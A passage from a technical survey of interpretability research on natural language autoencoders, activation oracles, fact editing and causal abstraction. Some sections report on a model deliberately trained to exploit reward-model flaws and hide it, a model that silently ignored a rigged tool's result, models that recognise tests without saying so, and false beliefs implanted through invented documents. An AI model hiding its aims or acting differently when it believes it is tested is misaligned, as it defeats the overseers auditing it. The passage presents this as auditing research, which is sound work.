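There are few direct measurements of how much these texts agree, but the analogy experiment gives a lower limit for one word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues sampled four independent descriptions of each vector. If a description of a given vector names the answer with probability $p$, two descriptions both name it with probability $p^2$. The average of $p^2$ over all vectors is at least the square of the average $p$. Two descriptions of the same vector therefore both name the answer in at least 64% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, though the rest of their text could differ completely. Agreement is also easier to reach in this test because the answer is the main content of the vector and the researchers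 sampled less randomly than Anthropic did.

Even a single description can contradict itself. Lek and colleagues ran an autoencoder on a sentence that gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of these surnames resemble the real one, so the fragments they share with it may help the reconstructor even though all three names are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions for their general themes and trust a claim more when it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

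Always choosing the most probable next word would give each activation a single text, but that text would still depend on how the researchers trained the verbalizer. For example, the verbalizer keeps the style of Claude's summaries after reinforcement learning, and its content can also depend on the warm start. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which Claude filled the starting summaries with implausible statements. According to Denamganaï, the resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as a standard one, although the experiment's judge rated only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. Two verbalizers can therefore get similar reconstruction scores while describing the same activation very differently.

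The reconstructor partly solves this problem, because it always turns the same text into the same vector and gives similar vectors for most paraphrases. Two descriptions could be treated as equivalent when their reconstructions are nearly the same. But the common form would then be a list of numbers again, which people can't read.

### What the descriptions leave out

A fraction of variance explained of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. The activation's length is also missing because the researchers remove it before training. Nobody fully knows what the unexplained part contains, but an independent version of the method gives some examples.

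Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026) trained a similar pair of models on Qwen3-8B, with descriptions of at most 128 tokens. The warm start used questions about activations and prediction of nearby words instead of summaries. Reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the originals, and 95.7% of them were closer to the correct activation than to any of 999 others. A description can pass this second test with little detail, because about ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item out of 1,000.

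The descriptions often preserved the structure of a situation but changed the details. In a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. Linear probes also recovered more from the activations than GPT-5 could recover from the descriptions:

| Property of the text | Probe on the activation | GPT-5 reading the description |
|---|---|---|
| Sports or another topic | 94% | 92% |
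| Singular or plural | 96% | 89% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 89% | 73% |
| Language | 99.5% | 51% |

The last result improved to 79% after Chalnev added other languages to the training text. The loss is clearest in arithmetic. After prompts such as "4 * 7 =", a probe identified the first digit of two-digit answers with 100% accuracy. The descriptions contained that digit in 52% of cases and never contained the full answer.

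Descriptions can lose useful details during training even as reconstruction improves. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked how well descriptions revealed several kinds of information during training on Qwen3-8B. Over the first 100 steps, descriptions became better at revealing the period of a historical text and the technique behind a mathematical answer. They then became worse at both while reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that, because the descriptions are short, details that help the reconstructor more may displace this information.

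Some information is also easier to read at other layers. Bazzani and Mossing's standard verbalizer, trained on layer 24, named some secret words more reliably when they gave it an earlier layer's activation. They therefore built a version that receives activations from 28 layers and a weighted average of the activations at earlier positions. It did better on most of their tests. The reconstructor still rebuilds only the layer 24 activation, so training does little to reward the verbalizer for mentioning information from other layers or positions unless it helps with that reconstruction.

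## How can we tell whether a translated activation is accurate?

A verbalizer is a language model, so it can write a plausible description of an activation without extracting much from it. As in the example of Italy and the euro, it may extract only the topic and fill in the rest from its training. The description would then give us no information that we couldn't get from the prompt.

### Does the verbalizer need the activation?

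Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, call information *privileged* if you can get it only by inspecting a model's internal state, not by prompting the model. They first checked whether the usual tests of verbalizers require such information. On the six tasks that Pan and colleagues had used, such as naming a country's currency, they gave an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B the input text and the question, with no activations. It averaged 64%, the same as the trained verbalizer. Ministral 8B scored 68% from the text alone, while the verbalizer scored 61%.

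They then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had another model answer the questions from the reconstructed text. This method matched or beat the verbalizer on four of the six tasks. A good score on these tasks therefore shows that the activations preserve the input, but it doesn't show that the verbalizer has found anything the original model added to that input.

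Li and colleagues needed facts that only the target model knew, so they invented people with attributes such as a country and a favourite food, and trained the target model on these people's biographies. The table gives the results for favourite music.

| Invented people | Text only | Patchscopes (no training) | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the social associations of the name | 9% | 37% | 33% |
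| The same attributes, shuffled among the people | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Made-up names and made-up attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the attributes were shuffled, the verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target model had learned, so the verbalizer was probably guessing from the names. In a follow-up with made-up attributes, the researchers also trained the verbalizer on facts of this kind, and it still got nothing right. A linear probe on the target model's activations averaged 25% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The activations therefore contained some of the information, but the probe's low accuracy suggests that the information was faint or hard to read.

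Verbalizers can succeed at this. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles sometimes named a secret word that was in the target model's training but not in its prompt. Later researchers have used this task to study when to trust an oracle's answer.

### Blind spots in specialised oracles

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle read a model worse after training on that model's own activations. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations.

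An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word and only 35% for oracles trained on a copy with the same word. These figures are for copies trained purely on the hinting game. When the copies had learned to refuse questions about the word, every kind of oracle did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

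The specialised oracles still contained the information, since a linear probe on a late layer could identify the word far more often than chance. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 also made the right word more likely again. When one model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one.

Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the cause. Perhaps the secret word left a trace in all of the oracle's training activations, whatever the correct answer was, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

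### Does an oracle know when it is right?

An auditor could tolerate mistakes if the oracle gave low confidence to its wrong answers. A confidence score is *calibrated* if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of producing such a score. It tested four oracles on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The oracles were right on 17% to 65% of the samples.

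An oracle's stated confidence did not indicate whether its answer was right. An oracle for Qwen3.6-27B stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer about the word "blue", and its stated confidence was higher on average when it was wrong. Sampling twenty answers and measuring how often the most common one appeared gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. This method was the best calibrated for free-text answers, and five secret words with known answers were enough to choose how random the sampling should be. With more labelled examples, rescaling the probability the oracle assigned to its answer worked about as well and required only one answer instead of twenty.

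An auditor who can list the possible answers gets better results by having the oracle score each one. With the 20 candidate words available, scoring them raised accuracy for every oracle, more than doubling it in the best case, and separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method. However, an auditor looking for an unknown secret usually has no such list.

Agreement between samples measures consistency, not accuracy. Bersia and Gaintseva found that their specialised oracles were often confident in a wrong word, so twenty samples could agree on the same mistake. Calibration on one set of secrets may not hold for an oracle with a blind spot.

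### False claims in autoencoder descriptions

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question, so nothing in the prompt suggests a particular answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found many confabulations when they had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into separate claims and check them against the input text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved.

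Other measurements are no more encouraging. Denamganaï cites work by Blank and colleagues in which nearly every description of Qwen3.6-27B's activations contained a claim that the context contradicted. The experiment with implausible starting summaries included a comparison autoencoder with ordinary summaries, and its claims also became less plausible during training. A judge rated 21% of them plausible after the warm start and 7.6% at the end. That experiment used a smaller model and measured plausibility, so it doesn't directly contradict the flat rate for Claude.

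Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description had the right subject but included a false claim that the passage mentioned a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. They also generated a separate description for the activation at each of the last ten tokens of a text. Claims in the final description were more often true if they also appeared in the descriptions for earlier tokens. This repetition isn't independent confirmation, though, because neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbalizer describes them all.

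All these results concern claims about the input text, which a reader can check without an autoencoder. Nobody has measured a comparable error rate for claims about what the model believes or intends.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a judge's score to the reward for the last 50 steps of training. The judge rated descriptions from 1 to 9 for accuracy, and a rating of $s$ added

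$$0.0213\times\frac{s-5}{4}$$

to the reward. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss on most other tests. When they had applied a similar reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead. The judge also ignored claims that it couldn't check, so this training gives no direct incentive to be right about the model's intentions.

### Hidden codes and copied text

The paraphrasing tests showed little sign of a hidden code in the Claude autoencoders' descriptions. Removing contradictory claims or shortening the description to two or three sentences damaged the reconstructions more than paraphrasing did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count this as evidence of a code, because both changes also remove ordinary information.

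Copying the input text is a simpler way to get a good score. Bazzani and Mossing trained a verbalizer on the activations from 12 consecutive tokens. On average, its descriptions shared a run of 11.2 consecutive tokens with the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full autoencoder. Most of the autoencoder's score could therefore come from quoting text that the reader already has.

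### Why a good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

Šekrst and Geld illustrate the problem with an invented two-part description of a state. The first part identifies the state as one that responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second explains it as the model choosing to break bad news gently. Suppose someone replaces the second part with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The reconstruction score changes only if the new words change the reconstructed vector, so a false explanation can get the same score as a true one.

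One reply is that true claims seem to improve reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true ones harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the effect was noisy. Šekrst and Geld answer that this experiment covered only claims about the input text. False claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if staying close to the topic improves reconstruction. And if true claims improved reconstruction much more than false ones, the rate of false claims should have fallen during training.

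Researchers can also treat descriptions as hypotheses and test them in other ways. In one case, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an analysis of its dictionary features supported this. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer, which led the researchers to find faulty training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers.

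Šekrst and Geld accept that such checks work for ordinary behaviour. They worry about hidden aims and deception, where an auditor of a deployed model may have nothing independent to check against. They propose editing only the explanatory part of a description. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support that part. If it does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

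This would be a useful filter, but a direction made from edited words may act on the model like a new instruction, as Šekrst and Geld themselves pointed out in the experiment on rewards for even numbers. If it does, the expected change in behaviour would not show that the original explanation was right.

### Picking the true account from a lineup

The argument covers what a reconstruction score can't guarantee, but not how often descriptions mislead people in practice. Denamganaï measured this with ideas from *emergent communication*, the study of how artificial agents develop a shared code by playing games. In one kind of game, a speaker describes an object and a listener has to rebuild it. In another, the listener has to pick the object out from similar ones. An auditor deciding which of several accounts is true is playing the second game, but autoencoders train on the first, which doesn't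 reward a description for ruling out false alternatives.

The test used 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma 3 12B. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation and up to eight false versions of each account, changing one or two claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright". A judge model then read the autoencoder's description and chose the account that fitted it best. Since the wording of the accounts might give the answer away, Denamganaï repeated the test with a description from another conversation and called that result the floor. The final score is

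$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}.$$

For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 12% of the possible improvement. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. When the judge read the conversation itself, the gain was nearly 100% for both models. Replacing the description with an activation oracle's answer gave 19% for Gemma, and a list of words from the logit lens gave at most 7%. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from. When the false options were accounts of other conversations, most methods that read Qwen's descriptions or activations gained 58% to 74%.

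Private codes don't explain the poor results. Qwen's descriptions showed no sign of a code, yet they helped the judge even less than Gemma's did. The evidence for a code in Gemma's descriptions was also inconsistent. Denamganaï used each model's reconstructor as a judge, comparing its vector for the description with its vector for each account. Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more from Gemma's descriptions than Qwen's reconstructor did, but 18 points less when the true account was paraphrased.

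Some of the failure may come from the activation rather than the verbalizer, because a single activation near the end of a conversation may not hold such details in an easily readable form. A linear probe on Qwen's activations gained only 17%, and its gain was no longer distinguishable from zero when the true account was paraphrased.

### When the transcript doesn't contain the answer

A second experiment by Denamganaï tested a fact that isn't in the conversation, namely whether a hint changed the model's answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Sometimes the hint changed the answer, and sometimes the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. The transcripts look alike in both cases, but running the model again without the hint shows whether its answer changes.

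Linear probes found this information in the activations. For Qwen, they ranked a case where the hint had mattered above one where it hadn't 73% and 72% of the time on two sets of questions. For Gemma, the figures were 87% and 76%. Yet none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no method that used them gained more than 8%. This is better evidence than the lineups that the descriptions omit information, because the probes found that information in the same activations. This evidence covers only one token position, just before the model gives its answer.

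Bazzani and Mossing included a similar test in their evaluation suite for autoencoders of Qwen3-8B. The main tests differ in how the researchers know the right answer.

| What the description should reveal | Material | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A writer's age or native language, or the period of a book | 901 blog posts, 849 essays, 996 excerpts | labels in the datasets |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | 438 cases where it did and 438 where it didn't | runs without the hint |
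| That the model has made something up | 62 office tasks that are impossible to complete | the design of the tasks |
| A secret word | 20 altered models with 100 prompts each | the models' training |
| A concept added to the activations | 58 concepts | the researchers' own intervention |

The first test partly answers Li and colleagues. Qwen3-8B inferred these facts better from the descriptions than from the texts themselves, for almost all of 32 wordings of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both used only the texts, so the texts do contain much of this information, which a weaker model misses.

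Scores on the hint test rose over the first 100 training steps and then stopped improving, even with activations from more layers. The judge also saw 48 other descriptions, labelled by whether the hint had mattered, so it could learn to use implicit cues in the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite later work by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several methods, including autoencoders, did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The probes for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma show that some of this information is present in at least one such case.

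The test for made-up information had a false alarm rate of about 1% on honest transcripts. Its results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing don't use it to compare autoencoders.

### Testing for unspoken awareness

Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should make Claude Opus 4.6 more or less likely to believe it, and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. They described 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware in that transcript if any description indicated a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

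- In real coding sessions, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.
- Steering the model towards awareness of tests raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and steering away lowered it.
- Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven tests, although several of the differences were within the noise.

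These figures aren't probabilities that the model believes it is being tested. If each description had a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, checking 50 of them would mistakenly flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss awareness of being tested. On a safety test that puts the model under pressure, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model expressed this awareness in its own words. Even descriptions of tokens next to those words showed no awareness.

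Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but argue that it could represent artificial wording or a familiar format instead of a belief. The two flagged coding sessions add to this doubt. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so a description that mentions testing may reflect only the topic.

### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

Researchers can check translations against a known answer by using a model that was deliberately misaligned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It had been trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. It then learned to exploit most of them and to hide that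 it was doing so.

An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd behaviour exploited known flaws. With an autoencoder, the agent could succeed without access to the training data, which it could not do reliably with earlier tools. The autoencoder also helped when the agent could search all the training data, but not when it could search only the pretraining data, where a simple search quickly found the invented documents. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit in any of these settings.

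In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions of this as a known flaw of reward models. The autoencoder helped the agent connect odd behaviours to their cause, but didn't help it find many more of them. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual flaws but not reward models.

The autoencoder's training texts didn't include the invented documents, but the autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model, which had been trained on them. The verbalizer may therefore have detected chocolate in the activation and supplied the Oxford study from that earlier training. If so, an auditor would still learn something true about the altered model, but couldn't conclude that the activation contained the study. Starting the autoencoder from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 would help separate the two explanations, although the results of Li and colleagues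 suggest that such a verbalizer might be unable to name a study that was absent from its training data.

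## Can facts be changed by editing a readable representation?

Lens swaps and edited descriptions change a model's activations during a single run, so the model returns to its old answer on the next one. Correcting a fact permanently requires changing the weights, and most methods for doing this start from an account of how a model retrieves a fact when given a name.

### How a model recalls a fact

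Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on prompts like "Beats Music is owned by", where the right answer is "Apple". At chosen layers, they stopped the last token from attending to parts of the prompt. Blocking the relation ("is owned by") cut the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music"), which mattered at later layers, cut it by up to 60%.

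They concluded that recall has three steps. Early MLP layers add information about the subject to the activation at its last token. Attention then carries the relation to the end of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in later layers extract the matching attribute from the subject's activation. This extraction happened in about 70% of predictions. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the activation at "Davis" would encode his instrument, his birthplace and many other facts about him, and "plays" would determine that the model retrieves the instrument.

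### Relations as linear maps

The last step is often nearly linear, according to Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", they approximate the final activation $o$, which predicts the instrument, from the musician's activation $s$ in a middle layer:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b.$$

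The matrix $W$ is the Jacobian of $o$ with respect to $s$, averaged over eight examples, and $b$ is the average offset. The constant $\beta$ is there because $W$ alone underestimates how much $o$ changes.

For 48% of the 47 relations tested, a linear map gave the model's own answer for most subjects. The clearest failure was the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J named 69 chief executives correctly, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Perhaps there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at one layer.

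*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear maps on more data to predict the unembedding of the answer. On a score where 1 means the right token always ranks first, the maps averaged 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. Like any probe, a trained map may recover information that the model doesn't use.

Hernandez and colleagues also ran their maps backwards. To make GPT-J answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they took the final activation $o'$ for Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar, and changed Davis's activation by

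$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o'-o).$$

If $W$ doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, adding $(2,0)$ to the subject's activation moves the output from $(2,2)$ to $(6,2)$. For the relations examined in detail, this kind of edit worked about as well as replacing Davis's whole activation with Stevens's.

The maps can also reveal a fact that doesn't appear in the model's output. When a prompt twice gave Oslo as the capital of England, GPT-J repeated "Oslo". Across nearly 12,000 prompts of this kind, a map applied to the subject's activation ranked the true answer in its top three 71% of the time. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the old fact is gone.

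### Writing a fact into the weights

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used *causal tracing* to look for where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored activations one at a time. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, and the MLPs contributed most of the effect at that position.

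Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix $W$ of one MLP as a store of keys and values. The vector $k$ entering the matrix identifies the subject and is the key, and the output $Wk$ is the value. For a new fact, ROME averages the key $k_*$ over texts that end in the subject's name. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer but barely changes how it continues "[subject] is a". The change to $W$ that writes this pair with the least disturbance to the other values is

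$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ records how keys are distributed in ordinary text.

Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix, the key for the Space Needle is $(1,0)$, and its value is $(2,0)$, which stands for Seattle. To change the value to $(0,3)$, which stands for Paris, ROME adds $(-2,3)$ to the first column of $W$. This doesn't affect a subject with the key $(0,1)$, but it shifts the value of a landmark with the key $(0.6,0.8)$ by $(-1.2,1.8)$, so that landmark also moves towards Paris.

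A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that MEMIT can handle about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods.

### Does it help to know where a fact is?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each fact at several layers. Edits generally worked no better at the layers where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

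ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. That can't fully explain why tracing failed to predict editing success, because the result also held for paraphrases, for other editing methods and for erasing facts. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

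A readable map of a model's knowledge could therefore be accurate without showing where to edit. A successful edit also doesn't confirm that the map is accurate, since the same edit might have worked almost anywhere in the model.

### Do the consequences follow?

If someone edits a model so that Rome is in France, the Colosseum should be in France too, and the local language should change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits, to test for such consequences. The table below gives results from *SUIT* (2025) for AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that avoids changing the values for a sample of existing keys. The table covers 100 separate edits about well-known subjects. Most of the examples suppose an edit that makes Miles Davis a citizen of France.

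| What the test checks | Example | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical implications | if Prince gains a sister, she gains a brother | 21% |
| Facts about the new answer | the capital of Davis's country is Paris | 48% |
| Indirect references to the subject | the man who recorded *Kind of Blue* is French | 0% |
| Other names for the subject | Miles Dewey Davis III is French | 100% |
| Other correct answers | Prince keeps his existing siblings | 100% |
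| Other facts about the subject | Davis still plays the trumpet | 60% |

Some of these failures come from the editors' design. They store a fact under its subject, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. Edits can also fail when a question requires a chain of facts. To answer "Where is the tallest building in the world located?", a model must first identify the building and then look up its location in a later layer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) points out that a fact written into a single layer may be in the wrong layer for this, and proposes writing copies into layers 5 to 20.

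*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) instead changes the architecture, giving a small model one memory that it reads repeatedly. It reports that whether an edit also changes two-step answers depends on the memory being addressable, so that the model looks up a fact in the same place for a direct question and for one step of a two-step question.

Newer editors do better but remain unreliable. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on GPT-J. On average, 63% of an edit's consequences followed, but 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same changed. The damage was greater for subjects with many similar facts nearby, as one would expect if changes leak between similar keys.

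Their own method, JNO, plans the edit and its consequences together, limits changes near facts that should stay the same, and rejects about 4% of requests as too risky. On Llama 3 8B, it answered 58% of two-step questions correctly, compared with 43% for AlphaEdit. But every method in this comparison also received a list of related facts to change, so the scores are little evidence of whether consequences follow without such a list. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) trained a second network to make consequences follow. This nearly doubled accuracy on the hardest questions, but the advantage was considerably smaller for unfamiliar relations and subjects.

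Edits carry over to paraphrases more reliably. After 2,000 consecutive edits, Llama 3 gave the new answer to 94% of reworded questions with AlphaEdit and 58% with ROME. Much longer sequences are now possible. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tests a method on up to 2 million edits, although the scores of several earlier editors fell to almost zero on long sequences. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), two methods appeared stable after 250 edits, but mainly because they left other facts unchanged while increasingly failing to make the requested changes.

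### Changing a fact by training on text

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared AlphaEdit with ordinary training on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbooks, that treat a false claim as true. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers checked whether Llama 3.3 70B used the claim when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and whether it defended the claim in a debate.

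AlphaEdit did badly throughout, though Slocum and colleagues had to split a detailed story into single-sentence edits to use it. Training on documents often succeeded in implanting the false claims, and linear probes for truth then classified most of them as true and the original facts as false. Convincing instructions in the prompt produced the same probe results, but the model often abandoned those claims when challenged, so a truth probe can't show how firmly a model holds a claim. Stricter probes still identified most of the implanted claims, but not the most plausible ones.

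The method that worked best did not use a map of the model's knowledge, and it also failed in some cases. One model, trained to treat an inverse cube law of gravity as true, used the law in physics problems but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### Changing one concept at a time

Many edits target a general property of a text, such as how positive it is, and these can also have side effects. Mueller and colleagues tested this with sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They also varied how often certain properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together in the training data. Linear probes identified the properties best until the correlation reached about 0.9. Most dictionary features responded to only one property, although each property was usually spread over about ten features.

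This separation largely disappeared when they steered the models. For each property, they set the best-matching dictionary feature to five times its highest normal value and used probes on the last layer to measure the change in every property. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended property by the sum of the effects on properties of other concepts. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three types of sparse autoencoder and two models, so the side effects together outweighed the intended effect. The strength of the steering may explain some of this, because it pushes activations well outside their normal range.

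When the researchers steered two features at once, the features' effects added up almost perfectly. Suppose feature A raises sentiment by 2 and past tense by 1, while feature B raises only past tense, by 3. Together they raise sentiment by 2 and past tense by 4. The features don't interact, but A still isn't selective, because it also raises past tense. If effects also scale with strength, subtracting a third of B would cancel this side effect. But an editor could only cancel side effects that somebody had thought to measure.

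### What a safe edit would require

Suppose a canonical form had a single entry for Rome's country. Changing it from Italy to France would be safe only if the model had no other copy of the fact and used this entry for every question that depends on it, however worded. The change would also have to leave unrelated entries alone. Present methods are far from meeting these conditions. Even with a list of related facts, JNO failed more than a quarter of the tests on Llama 3 of whether other facts about the subject stayed unchanged.

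A unique description wouldn't be enough to guarantee safe edits. Marconato and colleagues proved that models with identical outputs share certain linear relations at the last layer, but not that they respond to an edit in the same way. For example, one model might work out the Colosseum's country from Rome's, while another stores the two separately. Both would initially place the Colosseum in Italy, but if someone changed Rome's country to France, only the first model would then place the Colosseum in France. A canonical form would therefore have to describe how the model uses each entry as well as what the entry contains.

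Some consequences of changing a fact are not in the model. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the year might have a different length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues settle such questions by writing several paragraphs about the imagined world before they train the model. A canonical form could list what depends on the law of gravity, but the person making the edit would still have to decide which of those things should change.

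## Can a model's computation be written as a causal diagram or a program?

To predict what else will change when we edit one entry in a model's state, we need to know how the model uses that entry. Researchers try to describe that use with a small program that has named intermediate values. If we draw each value as a box, with arrows to the values that depend on it, the program becomes a causal diagram. The program is a *causal abstraction* of a network if changing a value in the program always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the formal theory.

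### Copying a stored value from one run to another

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the basic test with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose someone proposes that it runs this program:

$$S = x + y, \qquad \text{answer} = S + z.$$

They also propose a place in the activations where the network stores $S$. On the input (1, 2, 3), $S$ should be 3, and the answer is 6. To test the proposal, they run the network on (4, 5, 6), where $S$ should be 9, and copy the contents of the proposed place into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the proposal is right, the network now outputs 9 + 3 = 12. Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*.

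An answer of 12 is not conclusive. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so the network would also answer 12 if the place stored $x+z$ or $y+z$. Copying from a less regular input distinguishes all the possibilities:

| What the place stores | Answer after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Answer after copying from (4, 9, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |
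| $x$ | 9 | 9 |
| $y$ | 9 | 13 |
| $z$ | 9 | 8 |
| $x+y$ | 12 | 16 |
| $x+z$ | 12 | 11 |
| $y+z$ | 12 | 15 |
| $x+y+z$ | 15 | 18 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs, each with a base $b$ that receives the copied value and a source $s$ that supplies it. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the network $N$ and the program $P$ give the same answer after the swap:

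$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } N_{S\leftarrow s}(b) = P_{S\leftarrow s}(b)}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

A probe can find a sum that the network never uses, but a swap changes the answer only if later layers respond to what was copied. The Othello interventions relied on the same principle, but researchers used a probe to edit the network's representation of the board instead of copying activations from another game.

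Geiger and colleagues also applied the test to BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the sentences combine words such as "every", "no" and "not". BERT judged 88% of a difficult test set correctly, and its internal states partly matched a program that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase. A simpler network, which judged 46% correctly, showed no such match.

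### Learning where a variable is

A network may spread $S$ over many neurons, in which case copying any one of them would not work. Suppose that a state has two coordinates and that the network stores $S$ along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the base state is $(1, 3)$ and the source state is $(3.8, 8.4)$, measuring along this direction gives 3 and 9, as the program requires. Copying only the first coordinate into the base state gives about 4.7, and copying only the second gives about 7.3. Moving the base state along the direction itself, to $(4.6, 7.8)$, gives 9.

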